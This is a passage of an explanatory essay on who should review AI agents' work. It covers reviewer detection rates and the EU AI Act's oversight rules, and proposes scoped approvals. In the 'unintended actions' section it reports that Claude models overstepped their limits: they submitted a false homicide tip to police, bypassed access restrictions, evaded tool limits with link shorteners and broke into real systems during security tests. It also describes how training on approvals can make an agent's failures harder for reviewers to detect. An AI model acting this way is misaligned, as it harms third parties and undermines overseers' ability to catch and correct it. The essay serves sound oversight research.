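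An agent could also become harder to review without becoming more persuasive. Suppose its changes contain 100 failures, and the generalist would catch 60 of them. The developers then train the agent on the generalist's approvals, which eliminates 50 of those 60 failures but none of the 40 the generalist misses. The agent now produces half as many failures, but the generalist catches only 10 of the remaining 50. The generalist's detection rate has fallen from 60% to 20%, even though they review as well as before.

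In this example, the agent's failures fall by half, from 100 to 50, but the failures its generalist reports fall by five-sixths, from 60 to 10. A team relying on those reports could therefore think the agent has improved much more than it has. Regular planted failures and random checks by specialists would show the difference.

### Who noticed Claude's unintended actions

Some agent failures are actions on real systems, and these can go unnoticed for months. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes four kinds: exploiting a software flaw to run commands on a server, submitting a sensitive form on a real website, bypassing a restriction to reach data that required a token or a fee, and using link-shortening services to evade a tool's limits. Anthropic considers the practical impact minimal. Сизов's *Anthropic не може надійно контролювати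 своїх агентів на базі штучного інтелекту* (2026) reports that Anthropic found the problems in a review of its models' activity that began in July.

The best-documented case is a false tip about an unsolved murder. On 18 July, Claude Haiku 4.5 was carrying out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages when it reached a Philadelphia police site and submitted a form suggesting that it might have seen someone near the scene. Anthropic found the tip in its test logs 72 days later, on 28 September, as Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026) reports. Anthropic told the police on 7 October, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police say website received "false homicide tip" from Anthropic AI* (2026). The police had missed the tip because their site had marked it as spam, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026).

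When Anthropic's Claude model sent Philadelphia police a false homicide tip, the people best placed to judge the harm were the last to learn of it. Anthropic had told the model not to log in, make purchases or submit anything destructive, but Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) quotes the company's admission that "the instructions did not rule out form submissions". A generalist who compared the log with those instructions might have judged the task complete and missed that the model had submitted a false witness statement, which a detective would have recognised.

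The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, noticed another set of failures. It reported in August that Claude Mythos 5 had gone beyond the intended scope of a security test in nine of 43 runs, affecting real people and organisations. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) examines those runs.

A search that finds nothing can mislead people in the same way as a reviewer's approval. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search of about 141,000 records of security tests, which found three incidents in which Claude had broken into real systems. The search had overlooked a group of tests that also had internet access. Anthropic came across them in August while preparing records for METR, and they contained a fourth incident, from January. No reviewer had approved Claude's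 actions in these incidents, so they are not cases of false assurance from approval.

Anthropic then widened the search to 481 million records. An automated first stage looked for signs of internet access and passed 9.2 million records to Claude, which found the same four incidents and no others as serious. Finding all four again is encouraging but weak evidence. Even if they were a fair test, a search that misses half of all incidents would find all four about 6% of the time. The conclusion also covered only incidents of similar or greater severity. Anthropic published it on 9 September, when the false murder tip in its logs was still unnoticed.

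### The case for one generalist

One argument for a single generalist reviewer is that somebody has to look at the whole output. The approval of the Boeing 737 MAX, which neglected combined effects, is strong evidence for this. But a generalist who reads only the changed lines doesn't see the whole output, as the security defects that escaped review in Chromium OS suggest.

For the same reason, a generalist is well placed to catch errors where the parts meet, such as the blood test result that nobody's code checked, but there is little evidence that generalists do catch them. Ought's judges examined such connections and still overlooked missing evidence, although they saw only one step at a time. A generalist with the whole system and a list of each expert's assumptions should do better, but most approvals don't involve an integrating reviewer with such a specific task.

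A good generalist can also call in a specialist when the work visibly involves the specialist's subject. The web programmer can see that the page calculates a dose and ask the pharmacist to check it, even without knowing that the dose is wrong. This works less well when the problem has no obvious subject, like a number in a settings file. People are also poor at noticing what they have missed. Most of the doctors in the simulation trusted the drafts whose errors they had overlooked. It is therefore safer to refer every dose to the pharmacist than to refer only the doses that look odd.

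Clear responsibility is the generalist's strongest advantage. A single named reviewer can't leave the work to someone else, as clinicians did when they shared responsibility for abnormal test results. But responsibility mainly determines who must act and who answers for a failure. It may make a programmer read more carefully, but it doesn't give them knowledge of pharmacy.

### What a second reviewer costs

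A second reviewer who is no more likely than the first to catch a flaw will spend a lot of time for each one they find. Suppose a team has 100 changes, 10 of which contain a security flaw, and each review takes half an hour. Reviewers again catch 3% of the flaws without a security instruction and 46% with one, and their misses are independent.

| Arrangement | Review time | Flaws caught out of 10 |
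|---|---|---|
| One reviewer, no instruction | 50 hours | 0.3 |
| Two reviewers, no instruction | 100 hours | 0.6 |
| One reviewer with the instruction | About 50 hours | 4.6 |
| Two reviewers with the instruction | About 100 hours | 7.1 |

Without the instruction, the second reviewer spends 50 hours to catch 0.29 more flaws, or about 170 hours per flaw. With the instruction, the second reviewer catches about 2.5 more, or 20 hours per flaw. Twenty hours may be worth spending to catch a flaw that exposes medical records, but not one that spoils a page's layout. The actual time per flaw would be higher, because both reviewers would tend to miss the same flaws.

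A specialist who reads only the relevant part can take far less time. Suppose 10 of the 100 changes include a dose, one of those doses is wrong, and the pharmacist needs five minutes to check each. At the clinic's invented rates, the generalist has a 5% chance of catching the wrong dose, and the pharmacist has an 80% chance of catching it if the generalist misses it. The pharmacist therefore spends 50 minutes to catch an average of 0.76 wrong doses, or a little over an hour per wrong dose caught.

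The easiest way to improve on a lone generalist's review is usually to give that reviewer better instructions, and the next easiest is to add a few minutes of review by the right specialist. Having a mixed panel read everything makes sense mainly when a failure would be very harmful or when nobody can tell in advance which parts matter to which reviewer.

### What EU law requires

The European Union's AI Act sets rules for human oversight of AI systems in uses it classes as high-risk, such as hiring and some biometric identification. Article 14 requires developers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively and stay aware of automation bias. Under Article 26, organisations that use such a system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

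The Act requires a second person only when a system identifies people remotely, for example by matching a face on camera against a database. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. EU or national lawmakers can waive this for policing, migration, border control and asylum if they consider it disproportionate.

These duties do not yet apply. The Act originally set a start date of 2 August 2026, but EU lawmakers agreed that year to postpone it to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses, including biometrics, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

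Even then, the rules will not settle most questions about who should review an agent's work. Writing a website is not on the list of high-risk uses, so these articles would allow the clinic to have one programmer review its prescription page, though other laws, such as those on privacy and medical devices, may require more. The Act also does not specify which failures a competent overseer must be able to recognise. Two people with the same training would satisfy the rule for biometric matches, which is reasonable when both are answering the same narrow question. But two web programmers reviewing the prescription page would probably miss the same dosing error.

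### An approval that states its limits

A team that can't add more review can at least make clear what an approval covers. It can replace the single "approved" button with a scoped approval, which records what each person checked, how they checked it, and what nobody checked. After the clinic has fixed the first three failures, its record might look like this.

| Part of the change | Who checked it | What they did | Result |
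|---|---|---|---|
| Duplicate orders | Web programmer | Sent two requests at once to a test copy of the site | Passed after a fix |
| Access to records | Web programmer, asked to check security | Logged in as one patient and tried to open another's record | Passed after a fix |
| Dose conversion | Pharmacist | Compared the strength with the manufacturer's leaflet and worked out three doses by hand | Passed after a fix |
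| Retention period | Nobody | – | Not checked; the manager must ask a privacy lawyer before launch |

The third column matters as much as the names because "The pharmacist approved the dose" could mean that the pharmacist glanced at the screen, while a later reader can verify three worked examples. The last row shows the manager a gap that nobody had mentioned, so the manager can decide whether to delay the launch, pay for a lawyer or accept the risk.

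The record should also identify the exact version of the code. If the agent edits the dose conversion after the pharmacist has checked it, that row should return to "not checked", while the other rows can keep their status if the edit doesn't affect them. Boeing's safety assessments of MCAS went out of date in this way, and agents can change their work far more often than aircraft engineers do.

Scoped approvals also have weaknesses. Reviewers can fill in a form without doing the review, and the journal that sent its reviewers a checklist saw little benefit from it. The record also can't include a type of failure that nobody has thought of, so a long table with no gaps could give more false assurance than a single vague approval. A permanent row for "anything else", marked "not checked", would at least remind readers that the list is incomplete.

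The clinic could easily test whether such a record changes what people believe. It could show some managers the plain approval and others the scoped one, then ask each how likely the page is to still contain a wrong dose or an unlawful retention period. It could then compare their answers with the probabilities calculated from its detection table.
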